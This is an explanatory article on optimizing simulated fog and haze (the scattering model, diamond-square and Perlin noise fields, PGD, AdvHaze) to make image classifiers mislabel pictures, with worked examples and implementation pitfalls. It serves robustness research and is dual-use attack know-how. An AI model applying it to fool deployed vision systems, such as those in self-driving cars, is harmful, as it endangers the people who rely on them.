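# Adversarial fog and haze: optimizing noise fields and atmospheric scattering parameters to fool image classifiers

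## How fog is simulated, and which parts an attacker can tune

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "street sign" or "golf course". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. Researchers want to know how often classifiers make mistakes in bad weather. Real fog isn't always available when they need it, so they usually use software to add simulated fog to clear photographs.

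Some of the adjustable numbers in that software set how thick and bright the fog is, and others shape its patches. Test sets normally choose these numbers at random, as in ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made by degrading photographs from the ImageNet collection. *Benchmark fog* is fog drawn at random in this way, without reference to any classifier. *Optimized fog* is what an attacker gets by searching the same kinds of numbers for values that make a particular classifier err. The attackers who publish this work are researchers probing for weaknesses. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a fog attack as a stress test and gave the safety of self-driving cars as a reason to care about it.

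### The atmospheric scattering model

Fog and haze consist of small particles floating in the air, and the particles do two things to a photograph. They scatter and absorb part of the light on its way from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the lens, light that never touched the object at all. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PEIE*, a paper on removing haze from photographs, call the first effect attenuation and the second airlight. The formula that combines them is the atmospheric scattering model, which Ancuti, Ancuti and colleagues (2018), in *O-HAZE*, credit to Koschmieder:

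H = I·t + A·(1 − t)

Each letter stands for a value at one pixel, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). I is the brightness of the clear scene, and H is the brightness in the hazy picture. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, between 0 and 1. The airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself. I·t is therefore the scene's remaining brightness, and A·(1 − t) is the brightness the fog adds.

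Transmission falls with distance:

t = exp(−β·d)

Here d is the depth, the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the scattering coefficient, which sets how quickly the fog removes light. Each additional unit of distance removes the same fraction of the remaining light. With β = 0.1, an object at depth 5 has t = 0.61, and an object at depth 20 has t = 0.14.

With airlight A = 0.9, a dark pixel with I = 0.2 at depth 5, where t = 0.61, gets 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.12 from the scene and 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.35 from the fog, so its brightness more than doubles to about 0.47. A bright pixel beside it, with I = 0.8 at the same depth, rises only to about 0.84. The difference between the two shrinks from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.37. Fog reduces contrast because it multiplies the difference between any two pixels at equal depth by t. It also brightens every pixel darker than the airlight,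 since H − I = (1 − t)·(A − I), and at a given depth the darkest pixels brighten most. At depth 20, the same two pixels would have brightnesses of roughly 0.81 and 0.89, with almost no contrast left.

The model normally uses a single A for the whole picture and assumes the same β everywhere. Liu, Hu and colleagues point out that the model breaks down under uneven lighting. Near a bright sky or a lamp, light scatters several times on its way to the camera and produces a glow that the formula doesn't include. They also report that dehazing networks, which mostly learn from computed haze, often do badly on photographs of real haze, so a result on computed fog may not hold on a foggy road.

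Instead of simulating haze, Ancuti and colleagues used two professional haze machines to fill 45 outdoor scenes with it, and photographed each scene with and without haze under matching light. The wind had to stay below 3 km/h or the haze blew away. The 45 scenes took more than eight weeks, which makes the method too slow for producing a million training images.

Values of β can be compared between papers only if the scale of each depth map is known, since doubling all the depths and halving β gives exactly the same fog. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts its fog at β = 0.1, while Liu, Hu and colleagues draw β between 0.8 and 2, but the second fog is not necessarily thicker. Airlight values can be compared directly, and the two papers agree well on them. *AdvHaze* starts at 0.9, and Liu, Hu and colleagues draw from 0.8 to 1.0.

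With one β for the whole picture, the fog is an even veil whose thickness depends only on distance. Natural fog has banks and gaps. A programmer can get these by letting β vary from place to place, or by skipping depth altogether and blending in a noise field, a map of random values that change smoothly across the image. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, take the noise-field route for satellite and aerial photographs. They first whiten a fog map C a little, F = (1 − λ_w)·C + λ_w, and then mix it into the clear picture x:

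x′ = λ_b·F + (1 − λ_b)·x

This is the scattering formula with different symbols. The transmission t is 1 − λ_b at every pixel, and the airlight F contains the patches. The default λ_b of 0.6 therefore gives t = 0.4. Ignoring depth loses little realism when the camera looks straight down from a great height, since everything in view is about equally far away. It loses more in a street scene, where real fog looks thicker with distance.

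### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier f takes a picture x and returns a probability for each possible label, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its prediction is the label with the largest probability. A loss function turns these probabilities into one number that measures how badly the classifier did, given the true label y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability on the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. While training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

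When this works, the result is an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction. That definition is too loose for measurement because it doesn't specify what counts as resembling. The 2023 rewrite of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, fixes a set of allowed images for each original that the classifier labels correctly. Any image in that set that the classifier mislabels is an adversarial example.

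A fogged image must also remain clear enough for a person to label it correctly. This condition matters more for fog than for faint noise, because thick enough fog hides the object completely, and mislabeling a blank white rectangle does not show a weakness in the classifier. Kang and colleagues include the condition in their definition of an attack, which requires that the true label not change according to "an oracle or human".

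Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for adversarial examples. It computes the gradient, a list of slopes that give, for each number the attacker may change, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's loss, and how steeply. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the allowed range, and repeats. For example, if a number starts at 0, may not exceed 0.10, and rises by 0.04 with each step, it reaches 0.08 after two steps. The third step would take it to 0.12, so the projection sets it to 0.10, where it stays unless the slope changes sign.

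An attacker can use the same search to cause any error, by raising the loss for the true label, or to force a particular wrong label, by lowering the loss for that label. Kang and colleagues run the second, targeted kind of attack, and Zhuang and colleagues run both. This matters when comparing success rates, because forcing a chosen label is normally harder than causing any error.

### Moving pixels, and moving a renderer's parameters

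Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change pixels directly. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 brightness values, and in the most common setup the attacker may shift each one by a small amount, such as 8/255 (about 0.03) of the full brightness range. In this norm-bounded attack, any change is allowed if the new image stays within a small distance of the original. The result is usually a faint, grainy pattern that no weather or camera would produce.

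In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argued that pixels measure light from a physical scene, and that small independent changes to them correspond to nothing in that scene. They instead attacked through a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. The attacker changes the description, in their case the lighting or the object's shape, and the renderer computes the new pixels. In one example, they changed only the lighting on a T-shirt, and the classifier's top label became "miniskirt", at 28% against 21% for "T-shirt".

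To tune a fog parameter, PGD requires only the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, which the attacker can compute with the chain rule. For each pixel, the attacker multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel, computed through the classifier, by the slope of the pixel with respect to the parameter, computed through the renderer, and then adds up the products over all the pixels. The renderer must be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly enough with its parameters for the slopes to exist.

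The scattering formula is simple to differentiate. A small change in the airlight A changes a pixel at the rate 1 − t, and a small change in the scattering coefficient β changes it at the rate (A − I)·d·t. For the dark pixel worked out above, these rates are 0.39 and about 2.1, so raising β from 0.10 to 0.11 brightens the pixel by about 0.02. When one β applies to the whole image, its effect on the loss is the sum of its effects through every pixel. Brightening raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so much of the sum cancels. A fog with only one or two global parameters therefore gives an attacker little control over the loss, which is why the stronger attacks let the fog vary across the image.

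In general terms, let R be the fog renderer and δ the collection of its parameters. The foggy picture is x′ = R(x, δ), and the attacker looks for

the allowed δ that makes loss(f(R(x, δ)), y) as large as possible.

Kaufmann and colleagues give all their attacks this form, where "allowed" means that the size of δ is at most a strength limit ε. They measure size as either the largest absolute value in δ or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm-bounded pixel attacks are the special case R(x, δ) = x + δ. Benchmark fog fits the same notation, with a random δ instead of the worst one.

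Because ε limits the fog parameters and not the pixels, its values can't be compared across attacks. A modest change in the parameters can change the pixels a lot. The dark pixel above went from 0.20 to 0.47, nearly nine times the change an 8/255 pixel limit would permit, yet a person would see only a hazy day. But a fog attacker is limited to images that the renderer can produce. Fog attacks and small pixel changes can each produce images that the other can't, so a classifier's score against small pixel changes doesn't show how well it will do in optimized fog.

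A renderer alone does not guarantee realism, because an attacker who can set β freely at every pixel can produce nearly arbitrary noise. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem and had to smooth their parameter maps. Liu, Tao and colleagues avoided it in their lighting attacks by describing the light with a small number of smooth functions, which cannot represent fine-grained noise. Every believable fog attack has some restriction of this kind, and its tightness largely determines how strong the attack can be.

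### Two families of fog attack

In the first family, the attacker tunes the numbers used to generate a noise field. Kang and colleagues tune the random numbers that the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw fog, uses to shape the patches. The method of Zhuang and colleagues fits this family only partly, because it generates a noise field but then adjusts the finished fog map value by value, blurring it slightly after each step. Neither method needs to know how far away objects are.

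The second family tunes the physical terms, A and β, and leaves the depth unchanged. Gao and colleagues' haze attack is the main example. It needs a depth for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, so another neural network has to estimate it. Using depth makes the fog thicker over distant parts of the scene, as real fog is. The distinction between the families is small, since a β that varies over the image is a smooth map of numbers, much like a noise field. The practical difference is that only the second family ties the fog to the scene, through depth.

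### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the classifier's weights. NIST sorts attacks by how much of this the attacker has:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and weights, and can run PGD directly.
- A black-box attacker with query access can only submit pictures and look at the answers. Sometimes the answers include probabilities, which help in estimating the slopes, and sometimes only the final label.
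- A transfer attacker computes the fog on a substitute model and then tries the finished picture on the real target, in the hope that both models err in the same way.

NIST also describes gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

White-box access is a generous assumption about real attackers. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimizing anything. Optimized fog also requires someone to edit the image before the classifier receives it, because nobody can arrange real fog to match a chosen pattern. White-box tests are better justified as estimates of the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues give their attackers full access for this reason,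 and to avoid having to search by queries. If a classifier withstands an attacker who has its weights, weaker attackers and unlucky weather should do less damage, as long as the fog is of the same kind and strength.

Testing a classifier on optimized fog measures its worst-case performance only if the search found something close to the worst fog, which no run of PGD can guarantee. The test also doesn't show how much the search adds. If random fog of the same density already caused most of the errors, there would be little point in optimizing it. One question is therefore whether optimized fog causes more errors than benchmark fog, and whether the same classifiers turn out to be robust under both.

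The other question is what a classifier gains from training on optimized fog, whether that gain extends to fog it has not seen, and whether the training lowers its accuracy on clear days. This would be a form of adversarial training, the usual defence, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes as replacing the training images with attacked versions and then training on those as normal. The attack does not have to change pixels directly, so it can optimize fog parameters instead.

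## Building fog from a noise field that can be optimized

A program that makes benchmark fog draws random numbers, turns them into a noise field, blends the field into the photograph and discards the numbers. An attacker has to keep the numbers, because PGD will adjust them, and has to know how much each one changes the finished picture. The diamond-square algorithm, which ImageNet-C uses for its fog, makes both easy. Alain Fournier, Don Fussell and Loren Carpenter described the method in *Computer Rendering of Stochastic Models* (1982), and programmers have long used it to draw mountains and clouds.

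### The diamond-square algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid

The algorithm fills a square grid from coarse to fine. It starts with points that lie far apart and keeps inserting new points halfway between them. Every new point gets

value = average of its four nearest neighbours + amplitude × coefficient

The noise coefficient is a random number, here between −1 and 1. The amplitude starts at 1, and after each level the program divides it by the roughness decay, here 2. Early levels therefore set the large shapes, and later levels add smaller and smaller irregularities.

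The grid also wraps around, so the right-hand neighbour of the last column is the first column, and the row below the last row is the first row. The program therefore doesn't need to treat the borders as special cases.

On a 4 × 4 grid, written as (row, column), the program sets (1,1) to 0 and then fills the coarse level. Point (3,3) is the centre of a square whose four corners are all (1,1), because the grid wraps. Their average is 0, and adding a coefficient of 0.8 gives 0.8. Point (1,3) has (1,1) to its left and right and (3,3) above and below it, so its average is 0.4, and adding a coefficient of −0.6 gives −0.2. Point (3,1) has the same average, and adding a coefficient of 0.2 gives 0.6. The neighbours of (3,3) form a square and those of (1,3) form a diamond, which explains the name "diamond-square".

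| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 | | −0.2 | |
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | | 0.8 | |
| Row 4 | | | | |

The amplitude drops to 0.5, and the program fills the four new square centres. On a grid this small, all four have the same corners, which average 0.3. Coefficients of 0.6, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 give 0.6 at (2,2), 0.0 at (2,4), 0.4 at (4,2) and 0.2 at (4,4).

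Eight points remain. Point (2,3), for example, has neighbors of −0.2 above, 0.8 below, 0.6 to the left and 0.0 to the right. Their average is 0.3, and a coefficient of 0.4 adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

| Point | Average of neighbours | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1,4) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| (2,1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (2,3) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (3,2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
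| (3,4) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| (4,1) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| (4,3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The finished map has a thick bank around (3,3) and a gap at the top:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Row 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

### Almost as many free numbers as pixels

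The example used 3 coefficients at the coarse level and 12 at the fine one. If the coarsest level is level 0, the grid has 4^i points when level i begins. Each point adds one new square centre and two new edge midpoints, so level i uses 3·4^i coefficients. A 256 × 256 map has eight levels and 65,535 coefficients, one fewer than its 65,536 points, because the first point stays at 0.

The map's side length has to be a power of two so that it can be halved repeatedly. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 × 224 pixel images, so a fog program can crop a window of that size from a 256 × 256 map. The original ImageNet-C code works only at 256 × 256, but the developers of the machine-learning library yamle removed that limit when they adapted the code. The window has 50,176 pixels, fewer than the number of coefficients in the map.

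This kind of fog attack searches over far more than a handful of weather settings. Running the algorithm backwards recovers the coefficients from a map. In the finished map, (2,3) holds 0.5 and its neighbours average 0.3, so the offset was 0.2 and the coefficient was 0.4. The same subtraction works on any map once a constant shift has set its first point to 0, so an attacker with unlimited coefficients could draw a checkerboard or a portrait. The map looks like fog only because the coefficients have a limited range and the decay shrinks the fine levels.

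How much it shrinks them depends heavily on the decay. The table compares decays of 2 and 1.4, the ends of the range ImageNet-C uses.

| Level | Coefficients | Amplitude, decay 2 | Amplitude, decay 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 12 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 48 | 25% | 51% |
| 3 | 192 | 12.5% | 36% |
| 4 | 768 | 6.3% | 26% |
| 5 | 3,072 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 6 | 12,288 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 7 | 49,152 | 0.8% | 9.5% |

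The last row contains three quarters of all the coefficients. Suppose that the map spans about 3 units from its lowest to its highest point, that the program rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and that fog supplies half of the final brightness. A finest-level coefficient can then change its pixel by about 0.0013 with a decay of 2, which is a third of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale, and by about 0.016 with a decay of 1.4, which is about four steps.

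That second figure is half the 8/255 limit of the most common pixel attack, and it comes on top of the changes made by the coarse levels. The only real restriction left at that scale is colour, since grey fog shifts red, green and blue together. An attack with rough fog is therefore partly an ordinary pixel attack, and success rates for two fog attacks are hard to compare unless the decay is the same.

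### Turning the random numbers into inputs

An ordinary diamond-square program generates random numbers inside its loop and discards them after use, without recording how the output depends on them. To make the program differentiable, a programmer draws all the coefficients first, stores them and passes them to the drawing routine as inputs. The natural layout has three arrays at each level i, one for square centres, one for midpoints of horizontal edges and one for midpoints of vertical edges, each with 2^i × 2^i entries. A 256 × 256 map needs 24 such arrays.

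The rest of the routine only averages and adds, so every map value is a weighted sum of the coefficients, with fixed weights. Software for training neural networks computes the slopes automatically.

Kaufmann and colleagues say that benchmark corruptions inspired several of their attacks, including Fog, and that they rebuilt the generation methods to be differentiable. They describe Fog in one sentence, as optimizing parameters of the diamond-square algorithm. The coefficients are the obvious parameters to optimize, but someone rebuilding the attack from that sentence would still have to choose the coefficients' range, how to scale the resulting map and how to apply it to the image.

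Kaufmann and colleagues timed their attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and found that most were not much slower than PGD on the pixels. This is plausible for diamond-square fog, since a few dozen averaging steps take little time compared with a pass through the network.

They also compared the gradient search with a random search of 1,000 tries per image. Averaged over the eight main attacks of their benchmark, classifier accuracy was 74.1% under random search and 7.2% under gradient search. Those eight attacks don't include Fog, but random search is unlikely to work well there either, because Fog has 65,535 numbers to set.

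### How one coefficient spreads over a patch

A coefficient changes its own point, and every later average that includes the point carries part of the change further. In the 4 × 4 example, raising the coefficient of (3,3) by one unit would change the map by these amounts:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Row 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
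| Row 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Row 4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The chain rule multiplies each of these amounts by the slope of the loss at that point and adds the products. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 1 for each unit of extra fog at any point in row 3, falls by 1 for each unit in row 1, and doesn't change with fog in rows 2 and 4. Row 3 contributes 2.75 and row 1 contributes −1.25, so the slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient is 1.5, and PGD will raise the coefficient.

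The coefficient of (2,2) belongs to the fine level, where the amplitude is 0.5. It changes its own point by 0.5 and each of the four adjacent points by 0.125. The contributions from the adjacent points in rows 1 and 3 cancel, so the slope is zero and the coefficient does not change. The coefficient of (3,2) affects only its own point, and its slope is 0.5.

On a 256 × 256 map, coefficients differ greatly in how many pixels they affect. The first centre coefficient affects nearly the whole map, and its effects add up to 32,768, equivalent to raising half of all the points by one unit. A centre coefficient at level 3 affects a smaller patch, and its effect falls to a quarter at 16 pixels from the middle and to under a tenth at 24 pixels. Most coefficients at the finest level change only one pixel.

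A coefficient with a large reach doesn't necessarily have a large slope. A coarse coefficient's effects on the loss mostly cancel across pixels, as they do with a single β for the whole image. The fine coefficients can follow the loss pixel by pixel, but their amplitude is small. How quickly the amplitude decays from coarse to fine determines which coefficients do more damage.

### Adding the map to the photograph

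The map still has to become fog in a picture. One common way is to rescale it to a map m that runs from 0 to 1, add some amount c of it to the clear image x, and divide so that the result cannot exceed full brightness:

x′ = (x + c·m) / (1 + c)

This is the scattering formula again, with the same transmission t = 1/(1 + c) at every pixel and the map m as the airlight. With c = 1, a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 becomes 0.55 where the fog is thick (m = 0.9). Where m = 0, it becomes 0.1, which is darker than in clear air. Real fog would not darken the pixel this way.

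A programmer can avoid this by letting the map control how much fog there is and keeping the fog's own brightness A fixed:

x′ = (1 − c·m)·x + c·m·A

Now a pixel with m = 0 keeps its brightness, but the added realism limits the attacker. In the additive version, a change in m moves every pixel at the same rate, c/(1 + c). In this version, the rate is c·(A − x). With A = 0.9, a pixel of brightness 0.2 moves at 0.7c and a pixel of brightness 0.8 at only 0.1c, so the attacker can barely change a white wall or a bright sky.

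The two versions of the ImageNet attack apply the strength limit ε at different points in this process. In the 2019 attack, the range of the searched numbers doesn't depend on ε, so ε can only set the amount of fog, as c does above, and raising it thickens the fog. Kang and colleagues list ε values from 128 to 8192. In the newer general formula of Kaufmann and colleagues, ε bounds the searched numbers themselves, so raising it lets the attacker change the pattern more. Its values for Fog on ImageNet are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

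### Perlin noise as an alternative

Perlin noise gets its smoothness from interpolation. The program lays a coarse grid over the image and assigns a random gradient vector to each grid point. To find the noise at a pixel, it takes the dot product of the gradient vector at each of the four surrounding grid points with the offset from that grid point to the pixel. The result is positive if the vector points towards the pixel and negative if it points away. The program then blends the four results with weights that change smoothly across the cell, such as w = 3u² − 2u³, where u is the fraction of the way across.

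For example, a pixel in the middle of a cell with sides of length 1 has an offset of (0.5, 0.5) from the top-left corner, with x running right and y running down. If the arrow at that corner is (1, 0), its dot product with the offset is 0.5. The top-right arrow (0, 1) and offset (−0.5, 0.5) also give 0.5, the bottom-left arrow (−1, 0) and offset (0.5, −0.5) give −0.5, and the bottom-right arrow (0, −1) and offset (−0.5, −0.5) give 0.5. All four weights are 1/4 in the middle of the cell, so the noise is 0.25.

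A single layer of noise looks like evenly sized blobs, so programmers add several layers, called octaves, each with half the grid spacing of the previous one and a smaller amplitude. The sum is called fractional Brownian motion (FBM). The factor by which the amplitude falls from one octave to the next has the same role as the roughness decay.

In their FBM attack, Kaufmann and colleagues overlay several such layers and optimize the arrows. The noise is a weighted sum of the arrows' components, so the slopes are as easy to compute as for diamond-square. They present Fog as worst-case weather and FBM only as a distinctive noise pattern, but FBM's field could also serve as fog in either blending formula.

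For an attacker, the main difference is how many numbers there are to optimize. Four octaves on a 256 × 256 map, with grid spacings of 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels, need 1,360 arrows, or 2,720 numbers, which is about 4% of the diamond-square count. With a last octave this coarse, the attacker cannot add fine grain, because no arrow can make a pattern much finer than its own grid spacing. Diamond-square fog does have coefficients for fine grain, and the decay only reduces their effect.

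While a centre coefficient in diamond-square raises or lowers a patch, an arrow tilts it, thickening the fog on the side it points to and thinning it equally on the opposite side. With an arrow of length 1, the change peaks at about 0.26, a little under halfway to the next grid point. On a map that wraps around, the two sides cancel exactly, so the attacker can shift Perlin fog from one place to another but cannot raise its average. By contrast, the first diamond-square coefficient alone can raise the average of the raw map by half a unit.

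| | Diamond-square | Perlin octaves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the attacker tunes | One coefficient per point | Two components per arrow |
| Count on a 256 × 256 map | 65,535 | 2,720 (spacings of 64 to 8 pixels) |
| Effect of one number | Raises or lowers a patch | Moves fog from one side to the other |
| Average of the raw map | Adjustable | Fixed |
| What limits fine grain | Decay and coefficient range | Spacing of the last octave |

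The Perlin version is probably better when the fog must stay believable, and the diamond-square version when the aim is to find the largest error that such fog can cause. Diamond-square is also convenient because ImageNet-C uses it, so the optimized and random versions can share everything except the coefficients.

### Faults that weaken or distort the attack

Min-max normalization, the usual way to rescale a map to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. This is fine for benchmark fog but awkward in an attack, because every pixel's normalized value depends on the map's lowest and highest values. The 4 × 4 map runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so its value of 0.3 at (1,4) becomes 0.5. If the attacker raises only the peak at (3,3), by 0.1, the range grows to 1.1 and the normalized value at (1,4) drops to 0.45. Every other value below the peak shrinks by the same 9%, except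 the lowest, which stays at 0. The slope for the peak therefore includes a contribution from almost every pixel in the image, and it jumps whenever a different point becomes the peak.

Min-max normalization can also make ε meaningless. If the attacker halves every coefficient, the raw map halves too, but the normalized map stays the same. An attack that uses ε to bound the coefficients and then normalizes the map would therefore produce the same set of fogs at ε = 0.3 and at ε = 0.7. For ε to limit its strength, the attack must either bound the coefficients and divide the map by a fixed constant, or keep min-max normalization and apply ε to the amount of fog.

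Clipping causes a different failure. If a program adds fog without rescaling, a pixel of brightness 0.8 plus 0.5 of fog comes to 1.3, which the program clips to 1. A small change in the fog leaves the pixel at 1, so the gradient there is zero. Coefficients that affect only such pixels stop changing, and in thick fog over a bright sky these can make up a large part of the map. The classifier then scores better than it should because the search has stalled. Dividing by 1 + c, as in the additive formula, keeps every pixel within range. Clipping the coefficients inside the drawing routine also zeroes the gradient of any that are out of range, so a program should instead return them to their allowed range after each step, as PGD already does.

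The diamond-square algorithm never revises a point once it has set it, so a coarse coefficient at its limit leaves a visible spike. The spike is steepest near its tip. For a centre coefficient at level 1 of a 256 × 256 map, the effect is 1 at the centre, 0.94 one pixel away, 0.79 at 8 pixels, 0.5 at 32 and 0.25 at 64. The tips sit on a regular grid, so the fog can show creases and bright points along straight lines. Random fog has this fault too, but optimization tends to make it worse because PGD pushes many coefficients to the ends of their range. A classifier may then be reacting to the creases rather than to anything that resembles weather.

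Lightly blurring the finished map removes the tips but somewhat reduces the attacker's fine control. Shifting the map by a random distance before each use moves the creases, and the shift leaves no seam because the map wraps around.

Perlin noise is always zero at its grid points, because the offset from a grid point to itself is zero. If the octaves have spacings of 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels and all start from the same corner, their grids coincide every 64 pixels. The sum is zero at those points whatever the arrows are, so the attacker can't change the fog there, and a viewer may notice a lattice of identical grey dots. Starting each octave's grid at a different position fixes this.

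## Building haze from depth, transmission and airlight

Unlike noise-field fog, AdvHaze, the haze attack of Gao and colleagues, depends on how far away each object is. For a photograph I with true label y, it works like this:

1. A neural network called MiDaS estimates the depth d of every pixel from the photograph alone. The attack computes this map once and never changes it.
2. The program sets the airlight A to 0.9 and the scattering coefficient β to 0.1 and renders the hazy picture H with the scattering formula.
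3. It feeds H to the classifier and computes the slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to A and β.
4. It rescales these slopes to a standard total size and adds them to a running total from earlier steps. Each A and each β then moves by 0.01, upwards if its total is positive and downwards if it is negative.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times, keeping A within ε_A of 0.9 and β within ε_β of 0.1.

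The running total is the "momentum" in this update rule, MI-FGSM. Gao and colleagues set the momentum to 1.0, so old slopes count as much as new ones and a single odd slope rarely reverses the direction of the update. Each update uses only the sign of the total, so a β with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a large slope.

The airlight has the same value in the red, green and blue channels, so the haze is grey. At each pixel, the attacker controls only how much of the original colour remains and how much grey is added.

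Gao and colleagues do not report the limits ε_A and ε_β, but ten steps of 0.01 can't move either parameter by more than 0.10, so A stays between 0.8 and 1.0 and β between 0 and 0.2.

### From MiDaS output to depth

In *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) trained MiDaS to predict disparity, which is one divided by depth, rather than depth itself. The predictions have an unknown scale and shift because some of the training data came from 3D films and web videos, where nobody knows the spacing between the two lenses. PyTorch, which distributes the model, describes the output as "relative inverse depth". Larger numbers mean nearer.

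Gao and colleagues use the depth estimator's output directly as the depth map in the exponent and don't mention inverting it. Taken literally, this would put the thickest haze on the nearest objects and leave the horizon clear. Their code probably does invert the map, since the caption of their example pictures describes visibility falling with depth, but anyone rebuilding the attack has to work out the conversion themselves.

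One workable conversion rescales the MiDaS output to a number m that is 1 at the nearest pixel and 0 at the farthest, and then picks a depth for each of the two:

1/d = m/d_near + (1 − m)/d_far

With d_near = 5 and d_far = 20, a pixel with m = 0.5 gets a depth of 8. If d_far is 50 instead, the same pixel gets a depth of about 9, and the farthest pixel's transmission at β = 0.1 falls from 0.14 to 0.007. Both depth maps are consistent with the MiDaS output, but a hill at the farthest depth would be hazy in the first and almost completely hidden in the second. The formula also avoids a problem in the sky, where disparity is close to zero and inverting it directly gives an enormous depth, or a negative one if the unknown shift pushes the value below zero.

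The scale of the depths matters as much, because β has a fixed range. If the depths ran from 0 to 1, even the thickest haze allowed (β = 0.2) would have t = 0.82 at the farthest point, so the attacker could change the image only slightly. AdvHaze's success rates therefore depend on a depth scale that the paper doesn't report.

### How far a pixel can move

The scattering formula can be written as H = A − (A − I)·t, where only t depends on β, with slope −d·t. The slope of a pixel's brightness H is therefore 1 − t with respect to A and d·t·(A − I) with respect to β. The table gives both slopes at the attack's starting point, A = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for a dark pixel with I = 0.2. The last column gives the brightest value the pixel can reach when A rises to 1.0 and β to 0.2. The darkest value is always 0.2, since β = 0 removes the haze.

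| Depth | t | Slope for A | Slope for β | Starting brightness | Highest brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 2.12 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Near objects hardly change, because both slopes shrink to zero as d does. Real haze behaves the same way. When Ancuti and colleagues photographed scenes with and without machine-made haze, the parts closest to the camera looked similar in both pictures. This makes the attack harder, because the object a classifier has to name is often the nearest thing in the photograph.

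The pixel value is most sensitive to β at depth 1/β, which is 10 here. At much smaller depths, light crosses too little air for extra haze to have much effect. At much greater depths, haze already hides the scene, so a little more barely changes the pixel. The pixel there shows almost pure airlight, so its value depends mainly on A.

Changing β has no effect on a pixel as bright as the airlight, because A − I is zero. If I and A are both 0.9 at depth 5, the attacker can change the pixel's brightness only by changing A, and only within a range of about 0.84 to 0.96. Thicker haze darkens pixels brighter than the airlight, such as those of a sunlit white wall.

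Suppose the classifier's loss rises when the dark pixel at depth 5 gets brighter. The first step of the haze attack raises A to 0.91 and β to 0.11, which brightens the pixel from 0.475 to 0.500. About five sixths of that change comes from β. The noise attacks that Gao and colleagues used as baselines could change each pixel by at most 10/255, or 0.039, in total. The change from this single haze step is almost two thirds of that limit.

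Over all ten steps, the pixel can end up anywhere from 0.20 to 0.71. It can move up to 0.51 from its value in the clear photograph, which is 13 times the noise budget. But haze can only move a pixel towards grey-white, while the noise attacks set each colour channel separately and can darken a pixel as well as brighten it, so the larger range doesn't make haze 13 times stronger.

### One haze for the picture, or one for each pixel

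Gao and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The homogeneous version uses one A and one β for the whole picture, so the attacker has two numbers to tune. The inhomogeneous version gives every pixel its own A and β, or about 100,000 numbers for a 224 × 224 picture. Its results would normally look noisy, so the program smooths the A and β maps with Gaussian filters, which replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

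They ran both versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial learning at the NIPS conference. The targets were four widely used convolutional networks, and the attacker had full access to the weights of each. (The hazy pictures also fooled networks that the attack had not targeted, though much less often.)

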